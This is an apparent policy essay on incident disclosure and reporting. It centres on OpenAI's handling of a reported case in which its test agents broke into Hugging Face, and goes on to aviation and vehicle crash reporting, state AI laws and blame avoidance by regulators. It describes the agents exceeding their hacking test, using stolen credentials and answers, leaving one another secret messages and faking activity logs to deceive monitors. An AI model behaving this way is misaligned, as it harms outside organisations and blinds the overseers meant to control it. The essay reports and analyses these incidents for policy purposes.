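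At the start of October, OpenAI announced that it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents (Geo News, *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, 2026). The figure covers only notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, and said Hugging Face remained the most serious case it had found (IANS, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*, 2026).

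OpenAI gave up little by announcing the total once it had sent the notices. If each of 100 recipients independently had only a 3% chance of talking to a reporter, the chance that at least one would was about 95%. The notices are better evidence of candour, because many recipients would probably never have learned about the activity without them.

### Did officials react to the harm, the delay or the candour?

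A competitor deciding whether to be as open as OpenAI would want to know what prompted the investigations. The table lists the main American ones and what each official objected to or set out to examine.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Letter demanding that OpenAI keep records and halt such tests | Lack of control, missed warnings |
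| 10 August | Casar and 28 other House members | 23 questions | Slow detection, unreleased logs |
| 24 August | Alabama | Subpoena with 16 requests | Weak safeguards, possible deception of consumers |
| September | Hawley | Senate inquiry with 16 questions | Tests that continued after warnings, redactions |
| Late September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | AI safety practices |
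| 1 October | California | Subpoena | Cybersecurity risks after a series of incidents |
| 2 November | Delaware | Subpoena | The Hugging Face hack |

The officials on this list who complained about OpenAI's disclosure said it came late or left things out. None objected that the company had said too much. Commentators did ridicule OpenAI for its candour, but that would not worry a company's lawyers much.

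Actual harm explains the scrutiny only in combination with harm that might have happened. Hugging Face lost control of some datasets and credentials but found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The letters are mostly about what the same agents could do elsewhere. Hawley asked about banks, utilities and critical infrastructure, and the attorneys general wrote of an "imminent risk" to their citizens.

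OpenAI's delay in disclosing the break-in mattered mainly as evidence of poor control. Hawley objected most to OpenAI resuming its tests after seeing trouble. The company would have faced that criticism even if it had disclosed the break-in within an hour.

Florida, which signed the August letter, had already sued OpenAI in June, and six other signatories were among the eight states that sued it in October over ChatGPT's effects on users. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* counts a probe by 42 attorneys general as part of the pressure on OpenAI before Hawley's investigation. But that probe was public by 13 June, a month before the break-in, and concerns user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

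Investigators drew many of their questions from what OpenAI had published. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines the incident by reference to OpenAI's own blog post and Hugging Face's technical report, and quotes OpenAI's post in three of its 16 requests. One of the three is for every case in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed the existence of those cases in a bullet point on 28 July.

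Casar's letter shows a similar pattern, with six of its 23 questions referring to public statements by OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three others to press reports. The rest are questions that anybody would ask after a break-in, such as when it began and who stopped it. The Next Web argued that Hawley based his accusation of recklessness on OpenAI's own timeline, and that because of it the useful questions were now why the tests restarted and who approved that, rather than what happened.

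The evidence suggests that OpenAI's disclosures helped investigators decide what to ask, including in subpoenas, but had much less effect on whether they investigated. The attorneys general wrote their letter three weeks before the detailed report came out, using OpenAI's short post, Hugging Face's account and leaks to Reuters. Alabama demanded all documents about the intrusion, which would have covered the facts in OpenAI's posts even if it hadn't published them. Gaps in OpenAI's account also drew scrutiny, including Casar's nine unanswered questions and Hawley's complaint about redactions.

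### Three researchers lose their jobs

The same week it announced the 100 notices, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Nolan reports that OpenAI has not named the organisation, and that nobody has established publicly what the researchers shared. According to Bloomberg, at least some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure.

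Casar wrote on social media that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and asked what OpenAI was hiding. The timing makes his suspicion understandable. Korbak says he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and critics had already complained that METR got too little time and access.

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research group LawAI, replied that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers from being fired if they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not if they go to the press or private organisations. If the researchers gave information to an outside safety group, they probably had no legal protection, and Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect that kind of disclosure. He added that this does not settle whether OpenAI was right to fire them, and that he would wait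 for more facts.

His caution is justified. Details of OpenAI's infrastructure could help a safety group understand how agents escaped, and could also help an attacker get in. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to stop staff from sharing them, especially after its own agents broke into its research systems that summer. But even a justified dismissal can discourage colleagues from raising legitimate complaints, because they see who was fired without seeing the evidence.

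In August, the attorneys general had asked for broader protection than the law provides. They demanded that OpenAI take no action against staff for "protected whistleblowing activity" or for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct, and did not specify to whom staff must report. Their letter does not bind OpenAI, and it is not publicly known whether the researchers reported any such conduct.

Alabama's subpoena may also worry staff because it requests the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model test, with no limit on dates, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. These employees are the obvious witnesses for investigators. But an engineer who sent a manager a worried message two years ago could now appear on a list that OpenAI's lawyers compile for a prosecutor's office.

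Other staff left by choice. An OpenAI employee resigned that same weekend in an essay in *The Atlantic*, calling the company's current path unacceptable, according to *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026).

### Conviction or advantage?

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written by the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress to act before it adjourned and endorsed four California bills. OpenAI had already supported some state safety laws, but it had not endorsed all of these bills. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities and did not mention the Hugging Face break-in. He also wanted companies to send "prompt written notice" when their models break through another organisation's security during development or testing.

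The first reading is that OpenAI's leaders had become more worried, since they slowed their work when no law or competitor forced them to. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the break-in, and Altman told the reporter Alex Heath that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to a later issue of thezvi. Training of its next model, Astra, stopped for two weeks, and a larger run remained on hold. In September, OpenAI also reportedly cancelled the planned release of a new model after testing it. These actions are much better evidence of worry than any blog post, although a company under investigation also has a selfish reason to avoid a second accident.

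On the second reading, OpenAI wanted rules that would help it against its rivals. Lehane asked Congress to exempt startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier, and to avoid restricting open models, so OpenAI probably wasn't seeking rules too expensive for small companies. The rules would apply to a handful of wealthy labs, including OpenAI.

OpenAI had already spent money and damaged its reputation by searching its records and notifying victims, and a national rule would make Anthropic and Google do the same. Meta had reacted similarly after its settlement over teenagers' use of social media. OpenAI would also help write the rule's definitions. Under Lehane's wording, a company would have to give notice only if its model got past another organisation's security controls and "materially" accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The Medicare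 case would clearly qualify. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare probably would not get a notice, because agents tried to bypass its access controls but seem to have downloaded only public data.

Neither reading fits the dates well. On the day Lehane called for prompt notice, OpenAI had known for about four weeks that its models had accessed Australian government systems, but it had not told any of the agencies. It told the first two the next day. The policy staff may not have known about the review, or the proposal may have prompted someone to send the warnings.

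OpenAI was probably motivated by both public safety and its own interests, which are hard to separate because the same rule can serve both. Its position on the details would be the best evidence, for example whether it supports a reporting duty broad enough to have required it to disclose the wiki incident when it first knew.

### What the other labs disclosed

Platformer described the Hugging Face break-in as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. OpenAI's competitors therefore had no equally famous accident to explain, so their disclosures in these months are not directly comparable to OpenAI's. In September, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators such as METR check its safety practices and assess its models. This offer was broader than the six-day access METR and Redwood got at OpenAI, and Anthropic did not make it in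 response to a break-in by its own models. But the public will not learn of any incidents through these inspections until the evaluators report.

Outside testers also published some of the news about OpenAI's models. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed that, during the institute's tests, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real external accounts and services. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had found a separate case in which models reached the internet after being told they had no access. These disclosures suggest that q rises for every lab that lets outsiders test its models.

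A company that admits to fewer accidents has not necessarily had fewer. OpenAI found the Australian intrusions only because it went back through old training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. A competitor that has disclosed nothing similar may have searched its records and found nothing, or it may have had incidents it doesn't know about because it never searched. The public cannot tell which, so it cannot tell whether OpenAI was less safe than its rivals or just knew more about its own accidents.

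Officials' suspicion also spread from one lab to another. Hawley justified his investigation of OpenAI partly by citing three Anthropic researchers who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The FTC then examined Anthropic's safety practices as well as OpenAI's. This resembles the spillover in the experiments described earlier, although an agency that regulates a whole industry has good reason to compare its leading companies anyway.

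### Where the investigations stand

Two states have particular leverage over OpenAI because their attorneys general reviewed its corporate restructuring in 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the change after OpenAI signed a binding agreement that included a committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by early September and said his office had been involved since the start, according to the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico story. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October. The subpoena is part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models (Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*), and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas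 OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* links it to a series of incidents.

After reviewing the same restructuring for more than a year, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had decided not to object to it. Her office said at the time that it had secured action on safety from the company (Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). On 2 November 2026, it became public that the office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026)). If OpenAI broke the commitments it made in 2025, the two states could have a simpler case than Alabama, which must fit the break-in into a law against deceiving consumers. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) called the incident an "AI lab leak" when it announced its subpoena, but the legal question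 is whether OpenAI's conduct harmed or misled Alabamians as consumers.

The letters from Congress carry less force because they are not subpoenas. Casar set a second deadline of 15 September and Hawley set one of 1 October, but The Next Web noted that companies often answer such letters with documents that reveal little. In Australia, a parliamentary committee arranged to question OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. The European Union may have a stronger tool in the AI Act, which includes a duty to report serious incidents.

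The subpoenas are demands for evidence, so they do not establish that OpenAI broke any law. Their main value to the public may be the records of why OpenAI's staff restarted the tests in July after the agents had already caused an outage, a decision the company has described only in outline.

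## How fear of blame affects incident reporting systems

OpenAI largely decided for itself which of its models' intrusions to publish, and when. Incident reporting systems take part of that decision away from the company by asking or requiring people to report accidents and near misses to a regulator or a shared database. But the people who know most about a failure are often the ones others would blame for it, so they need a reason to report it.

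### How the aviation scheme works

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the investigation revealed how little information people in aviation shared. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting scheme in 1975.

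Anyone can report an aviation safety problem to NASA, which has no power to fine people or suspend their licences. Reporters include pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers. Under the procedure in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It then deletes anything in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and its regulations bar it from using them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents.

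The FAA may still learn of a mistake in another way, such as from radar records. It can then rule that the pilot broke the law, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence. The pilot must also have had no violation on record for the previous five years, and must use the stamped strip to prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days.

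NASA sends reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. If a similar scheme had covered the hypothetical crash, an engineer could have used it to report the software's mistake in simulation, but the safety driver could not have used it after the cyclist died. NASA's scheme mostly collects near misses and minor errors, which people have less to fear from reporting.

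NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports in a typical year. AOPA notes that pilots often file to qualify for the FAA penalty waiver, so the total partly reflects how often pilots think the FAA may have noticed a mistake. The reports can help NASA understand how a mistake happens, but not how common it is.

### What happens when punishment changes

Denmark provides striking evidence that fear suppresses reports. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for reporting their own mistakes, and journalists could obtain the reports. In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected people who filed reports from punishment unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

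No one believes the 65-fold rise in reports means that controllers made 65 times as many mistakes. But the law changed the rules on punishment, confidentiality and mandatory reporting at the same time, and Naviair also worked to win its controllers' trust, so the rise doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Amy Edmondson (1996) studied medication errors in eight nursing units at two American hospitals. Units whose nurses described their manager as open to discussing mistakes had more detected errors, although she had expected the best-run units to have the fewest. An assistant who did not know the error rates interviewed staff and ranked the units by openness, and the ranking closely matched the rates. The sample was small, but the finding fits the Danish experience.

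Fear of blame only partly explains why staff don't report incidents. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff had not thought of most of the others as events they should report. Sue Evans and colleagues (2006) found that doctors and nurses at six South Australian hospitals most often cited a lack of feedback as a barrier to reporting. Removing the threat of punishment would not have fixed either problem.

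Reporting can be nearly complete when nobody is at fault. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Few people would blame a pilot for such a collision. Several groups also report these collisions independently, so the FAA can learn of one even if the crew doesn't report it.

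### Why counts mislead

Suppose company A has 100 incidents in a year and reports 90 of them, while company B has 200 and reports 60. Anyone who compares only the number of reports will think B is safer.

| | Actual incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Company B | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Company A after bad publicity | 100 | 50% | 50 |

B has twice as many incidents as A but files two-thirds as many reports. B will look safer than A as long as it reports fewer than 90 of its 200 incidents, or 45%. If newspapers then call A the most dangerous company in the industry, A's managers may start counting fewer events as incidents. In the last row, A's reports fall by 44% although its cars or models are as dangerous as before.

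A second source can correct the count. Suppose the police have records of 40 of B's incidents, and B reported 12 of them. If those 40 are typical, B reports about 30% of its incidents, so its 60 reports imply a total of about 200. The estimate is too low if the police mostly hear about serious incidents, which B is also more likely to report.

Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) checked the injuries in 38 American construction companies' official logs against insurance records. Companies where workers described a poor safety climate had left out 81% of recordable injuries, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. A regulator that used the logs to decide which companies to inspect would have been too lenient on those with a poor safety climate.

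### The crash in Spring, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire. Both men inside died. The driver was in the back seat when rescuers reached the car. The Dallas Express quotes Mark Herman, a local constable, as saying the preliminary investigation was finding that "there was no one at the wheel". He added that the investigation was not complete, but his statement led to widespread coverage and questions about Tesla's driver-assistance technology.

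In May, NTSB (2021) reported that in tests with a similar car at the crash site, Autopilot's steering function was not available. Autopilot needs both that function and its cruise control. In October, the NTSB announced that both front seats were occupied when the car crashed, and that it had reached 67 mph in the last five seconds. NTSB's final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, came out in February 2023, nearly 22 months after the crash. It gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. According to Fortune (2023), he had apparently moved to the back seat after the impact. Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters that the car's data showed no use of Autopilot while he owned it.

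On 29 June 2021, ten weeks after the crash in Spring, NHTSA issued its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). The timing suggests a link to the Spring crash, but in the current text NHTSA justifies the order by how quickly the technology is evolving and mentions no particular crash.

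Whatever prompted the order, NHTSA had good reason to want better information. Manufacturers were already filing quarterly "early warning" reports, but NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that these reports covered a crash only if a third party had alleged a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had automation.

### What companies must report

The order applies to a crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A company must report crashes it hears about, including through press reports and lawsuits, even if it has not verified the facts. It therefore cannot wait for the end of an investigation as long as the one in Spring. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several of the order's requirements, effective 16 June 2025.

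| Type of crash | Before the 2025 amendment | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within 1 day, update within 10 | Report within 5 days |
| An airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, Level 3 or above | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, Level 2 | 5 days | No report required for towing alone |
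| Less serious crash, Level 3 or above | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if there is less damage but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| No new crashes that month | Written confirmation | Nothing |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports was far below that maximum.

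NHTSA found that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly serious crash. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. In 2026 it asked to extend the requirements for another three years, and it has not amended the order again.

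Some of the simplifications make concealment easier. Under the old rule, a company hiding its only crash in a month had to falsely state that it had nothing to report, but now it can say nothing. A car maker and its software supplier might also both have had to report the same crash, while now one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information. NHTSA found that duplicates were confusing and of little use to investigators, but a second report can reveal what the first company left out.

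The drop in totals after June 2025 is partly due to the new rules. The categories are also unreliable because, according to NHTSA's data page, companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa.

### Tesla's redacted narratives

NHTSA treats most of a crash report as public. A company can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Of these, readers most need the narrative to judge who was at fault.

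Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that Tesla was the only company running automated vehicles to redact every crash narrative. Tesla argued that competitors could use the narratives to assess its progress. As late as 9 March 2026, it asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) to keep material about eight of its reported crashes confidential. By May it had released all 17 narratives, which cover its robotaxi tests in Austin, Texas, from July 2025 to March 2026.

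In eight of the crashes, another road user hit the Tesla, six times while the Tesla was stopped. In another eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a fence, a pole or a parked truck. The remaining crash involved a dog, which ran away. In two of the collisions with stationary objects, a remote worker was driving because the safety monitor in the car had asked for help.

Tesla had therefore concealed evidence that was mostly in its favour. While the narratives were secret, the public could see only the total of 17, which critics could interpret as 17 failures and supporters as 17 mistakes by other drivers. The secrecy also hid the two crashes under remote control, including one into a fence. These raise the question of who is at fault when the person driving is not in the car, which cannot be answered from the total.

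### State laws on frontier AI

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the duty to report accidents involving the most capable models comes from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, the deadline is 24 hours if harm is imminent.

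Incident reports under California's AI law can be very short. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists their contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, another law firm. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law, though officials may pass them on. Members of the public can also submit reports.

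New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a deadline of 72 hours. Illinois has followed with SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three also define a critical safety incident in the same way, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The definition covers four kinds of event:

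- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

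### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

The first three categories do not fit because nobody was hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion. That leaves the deception category, which applies only if several elements are all present. Arnold and Llerena examined those elements in July 2026, days after OpenAI's admission.

| Element | Reasons to think it was present | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
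| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had hidden it |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking skills on set tasks and was not meant to provoke an attack on a real company | The break-in happened during an evaluation |
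| It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Agents that can hack by themselves can do more damage | Most improvements in capability have that effect, and the harm was far from catastrophic |

They concluded that the laws arguably did not require a report. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

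Snow spoke more than two weeks before the fullest evidence came out. At the end of August, METR's investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a much clearer case of deceiving a monitor than stealing test answers, so the first element now looks likely to be met. The second is probably met too, since, as KQED noted, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers.

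The third element remains the hardest. Under SB 53, possible routes to catastrophe include unsupervised cyberattacks and models evading their developer's control, and the agents did both. But the incident must also show that an event killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or costing over $1 billion, has become materially more likely, and a lawyer could reasonably argue either side of that question.

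This uncertainty matters because the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. To report under the deception category, a company has to tell the state that its own model deceived it and made a catastrophe more likely. A company afraid of blame has a strong reason not to report doubtful cases. Arnold and Llerena add that nobody may be able to tell whether an incident involved deception until it has been investigated, although the report is supposed to provide information for that investigation.

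A report to the state about the Hugging Face incident would have added little to what OpenAI had already published. The gap in SB 53's coverage matters more for incidents that OpenAI had not published, like the one at the German wiki, which Mission Local notes the law did not cover either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

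Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. That bill would have required annual outside audits, which might have found the warning signs in May, but Wiener is defending his own bill while running for Congress. OpenAI had also opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August 2026 it called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

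### The European rules

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines that depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

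The five-day category fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than anything in the California law, because a breach can count without an injury or a billion dollars in damage. However, the agents ran partly on a model OpenAI had not released, and the Act mainly regulates models on the European market.

The wiki incident is a harder case even in Europe. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language site. OpenAI signed the code, but Constantin (2026) argues in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the incident is not clearly either a security breach or a serious harm. Both the American and the European rules mostly classify incidents by damage, but an incident that does almost no damage can still be alarming because of what it reveals about the models.

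### Proposals for better reporting

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the information would change officials' understanding of the risks. Developers would have to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt. Short reports would be enough for most incidents, and agencies could demand details about the serious ones. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments. Without these, a company could avoid having to report what its assessments find by assessing less, an incentive that lawsuits also create.

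In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and reports from the public, all in a common format. They found that relying on voluntary reports in health care had left some incidents unreported and produced data that could not be compared. They also recommend an independent agency to investigate the most significant incidents.

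Wei and Heim studied nine industries, including nuclear power, rail and pharmaceuticals, and concluded that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim recommend separate systems for the two purposes. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

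Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favourably than Arnold and Llerena do. In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they defend the law's approach of trusting companies to manage risks while giving government the means to check their claims. But they also conclude that California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

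### The disagreement over confidentiality

Existing systems keep different things secret.

| System | Who was involved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation scheme | Hidden, even from the regulator | Published without identifying details |
| NHTSA's order | Company named publicly | Public, except for three fields that a company may ask to keep secret |
| SB 53 | Company known to the state | Exempt from public records requests |
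| AI Incident Database | Usually named | Public |

NHTSA publishes crash reports by default partly because most of the facts are already available from the police. That reason doesn't apply to an accident inside a lab, which produces no police report. SB 53 keeps the contents of incident reports from the public but gives the company's name to the office that receives them. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can also pass reports on to others. These rules protect trade secrets but do little for a company that fears punishment by the state.

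Arnold and Llerena want both confidentiality and wide sharing. They would let companies submit anonymous, aggregated reports and would protect the companies' intellectual property. They would also share information with governors, legislators, the federal government and allied countries, and publish it where appropriate. They say that outside experts, discussing the Hugging Face break-in openly online, identified many of the questions officials should ask. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so a company may doubt a promise of confidentiality when its reports will be shared so widely.

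Anonymity also works less well for AI labs than for pilots. An anonymous report about a missed altitude could come from any of hundreds of thousands of people, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. If an anonymous report had described agents escaping from a hacking test and attacking a site that hosts models, journalists would have needed only a few phone calls to trace it to OpenAI.

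The aviation waiver would be hard to copy for a different reason. It removes most of what a pilot fears, which is a fine or a suspended licence. An AI lab's potential losses come mainly from lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity, so waiving a $1 million penalty would give it little more reason to report. The state could offer more protection by barring victims from using the reports in court, but victims would then lose evidence they may have no other way to obtain.

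Individual employees are closer to the position of pilots, because they fear losing their jobs. An engineer who reports a near miss to a body like NASA mainly needs protection from their employer. But a lab's managers can often guess who wrote a report from its details, especially if only a few people worked on the test.

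## How regulators act under public pressure

Officials who receive incident reports can face blame themselves. In the hypothetical crash, officials at the state agency must decide whether to suspend the car maker's permit while reporters ask why the agency granted it.

### Why officials fear blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, the tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. American state governors, for example, lose support when unemployment rises but gain little when it falls. The table applies his argument to the licensing agency and describes what the public would see after each decision.

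| Decision | If the software is more dangerous than human drivers | If the software is safer than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the test | No second death, and nobody can name the person it saved | More crashes by human drivers, which look like ordinary crashes |
| Let the test continue | A second victim, killed after officials had a warning | Fewer crashes, and nobody can name the people spared |

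Only one of the four outcomes gives reporters both a victim and an official decision to blame. A regulator who mainly wants to avoid blame will therefore suspend the test, even if the software is probably safer than a human driver.

The same motive can lead officials to do too little. Weaver's list of blame-avoiding strategies includes keeping an issue off the agenda, scapegoating, passing the buck and joining whichever side is winning. The licensing agency could wait for the end of a federal investigation, say that vehicle defects are NHTSA's business or point to the safety driver. Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), distinguishes between managing how a decision looks, arranging for someone else to make it, and choosing policies that leave little room for criticism. Adding a box for known errors to a form is a policy of this last kind, and the box helps only if somebody reads the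 answers. Arizona's governor acted within days of the Tempe crash, but he suspended only Uber and left the testing rules as they were.

Blame can also stop legislation. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver warned that stalemate is the usual result when politicians mostly attack one another. Officials may also be wrong to think that deflecting blame protects them. In survey experiments for *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (2022), Miller and Reeves found that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. The finding may not apply to the civil servants who make most licensing decisions, because they have less to gain from looking like leaders.

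### How alarm spreads

Public pressure depends on how common people think a danger is, and they often judge that by how easily an example comes to mind. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this can lead to an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more people talk about it, and people talk about it more because it seems plausible.

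Legislators may come to agree in public about a danger because they learn from what others appear to believe and because they adjust what they say to stay on good terms with others. Suppose ten legislators each have a weak private impression of whether robotaxis are dangerous, and the first two to speak say that they are. The third doubts it but gives the two statements more weight than that doubt, and agrees. Each later speaker has even more reason to agree, so all ten may endorse the claim based on the private impressions of only two. A legislator who still has doubts may keep quiet, because questioning the danger the week after a death looks callous.

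Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and accept that the activists' campaigns sometimes do good. A cascade could also start without an activist. After the crash in Spring, Texas, a constable's early remark that nobody was at the wheel spread much more widely than the investigators' later correction. To limit the harm, Kuran and Sunstein propose better insulating civil servants from mass demands for new rules, and creating an accessible scientific database where people can check risks for themselves.

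The political scientist Moshe Maor studied what happens when governments give in to such demands. In *Policy Overreaction* (2012), he defined an overreaction as a policy whose benefits do not offset its social costs, real or perceived. Perceived costs are hard to measure and change with the news. A narrower test is whether a measure can be expected to prevent more harm than it adds.

### Testing a robotaxi suspension

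Suspending a robotaxi service prevents the serious-injury crashes its cars would have had, but adds crashes by the human drivers who replace them. Human drivers will cover only a share of the miles the robotaxis would have driven, because some passengers will skip the trip or take a train. The suspension therefore reduces harm only if the robotaxis' rate of serious-injury crashes per mile is greater than the human rate multiplied by that share.

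Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a month and the state suspends it for five months, removing 20 million miles of driving. If human drivers cover 80% of those miles and have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, they would have 3.2 serious crashes over 16 million miles. These round numbers are illustrative, although the human crash rate is close to benchmarks that Waymo's researchers use.

| Robotaxis compared with human drivers | Robotaxi rate (a) | Crashes prevented | Crashes added | Net effect of the suspension |
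|---|---|---|---|---|
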